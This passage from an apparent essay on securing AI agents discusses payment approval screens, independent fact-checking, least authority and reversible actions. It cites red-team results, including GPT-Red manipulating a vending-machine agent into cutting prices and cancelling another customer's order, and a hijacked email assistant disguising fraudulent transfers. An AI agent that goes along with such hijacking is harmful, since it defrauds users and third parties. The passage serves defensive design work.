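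The model should therefore not decide whether somebody has approved an action. In the email assistant, the program that makes payments can wait until the user confirms a particular payment on a screen the main agent can't operate. That screen should take the amount and account number from the payment request itself. If the main agent writes the description, a hijacked agent can describe a fraudulent transfer as a routine bill. The program must also block any payment that differs from what the user saw, or an agent could change the account after the user confirms.

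An approval screen protects the user only if they read it, and people who approve 93% of routine requests may stop reading. So the requests have to be rare. Suppose the assistant handles 40 invoices a month, and 38 are for ordinary sums to accounts the user has paid before. If the assistant asks only about the other two, the user has some reason to look. Even then, the user can't tell from an unfamiliar account number whether it belongs to the supplier or a thief.

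### Checking facts somewhere else

To tell the two apart, the user needs a source that the email's sender can't influence, such as the list of approved payees. When a known supplier seems to have changed accounts, the user can also phone them on a number from an old contract.

In Mao and colleagues' results, risk spread much less often when a correction came early. When all four sub-agents had reported and a contradiction had arrived, the risk kept spreading in 13.4% of tasks if the correction came before the first action, and in 56.5% if it came after. The orchestrator also continued to prefer the harmful answer more often when the correction came from its own model family (24.0% of tasks) than when it came from another (3.3%). The groups of runs being compared may differ in other ways, so these results only suggest what an earlier or more independent check would achieve.

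Checking a summary with a second model is a weak substitute for checking it against a separate source. If two checkers each miss 10% of false summaries for unrelated reasons, together they miss 1%. If both are copies of one model and fail on the same hidden line in the email, together they miss close to 10%. A checker from another developer may help with hidden instructions, but not with a false account number stated openly.

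Checking first also takes time. In one of the three kinds of agent software that Mao and colleagues tested, checking raised the average time per task from 153 to 341 seconds. That delay would irritate someone waiting for a chatbot to answer, but it hardly matters for an invoice due at the end of the month.

### Limits that hold after the model gives way

Least authority means giving a reader only the powers its task requires. The details of those powers matter, as an office vending machine run by an AI agent shows. OpenAI let GPT-Red attack the machine, built by Andon Labs, and GPT-Red met all three of its goals, according to Help Net Security. It cut the price of one item to the permitted minimum of $0.50, had the agent list an expensive new item at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order.

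The minimum price limited the loss on the first item after the model gave in. It did much less for the expensive item, because the minimum was $0.50 for everything in the machine. A minimum based on each item's cost would have protected the owner better. No price limit could protect the other customer's order. For that, the machine's software would have had to accept a cancellation only from the person who placed the order. The lack of that check is an example of Hardy's confused deputy problem.

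Likewise, a monthly cap on the email assistant's payments doesn't protect the calendar. The assistant needs a separate limit for each kind of harm, and each limit will sometimes block a legitimate request.

### Making actions reversible

Mistakes that pass every check do less damage if somebody can undo them. In TrustFork, once the dangerous action was complete, the harm remained at the end of the run in 96.1% of cases. TrustFork recorded an expected path to recovery for each task, but the runs rarely ended in recovery. Developers therefore can't count on agents to repair their own mistakes, and should build in ways for a person or program to undo them.

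For the email assistant, that could mean holding the first payment to any new account for a day, and keeping deleted appointments where the user can restore them. The delay helps only if somebody checks the payment during it. A user who overlooked a false account number on the confirmation screen may well overlook it again in a reminder, but a notice sent to the supplier at an address already on file reaches somebody who can recognise the error immediately.

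Leaked information is the hardest case. A developer can cancel a stolen key and issue another, but can't take back a customer list once a stranger has read it, so the check for secrets has to come before the message leaves.
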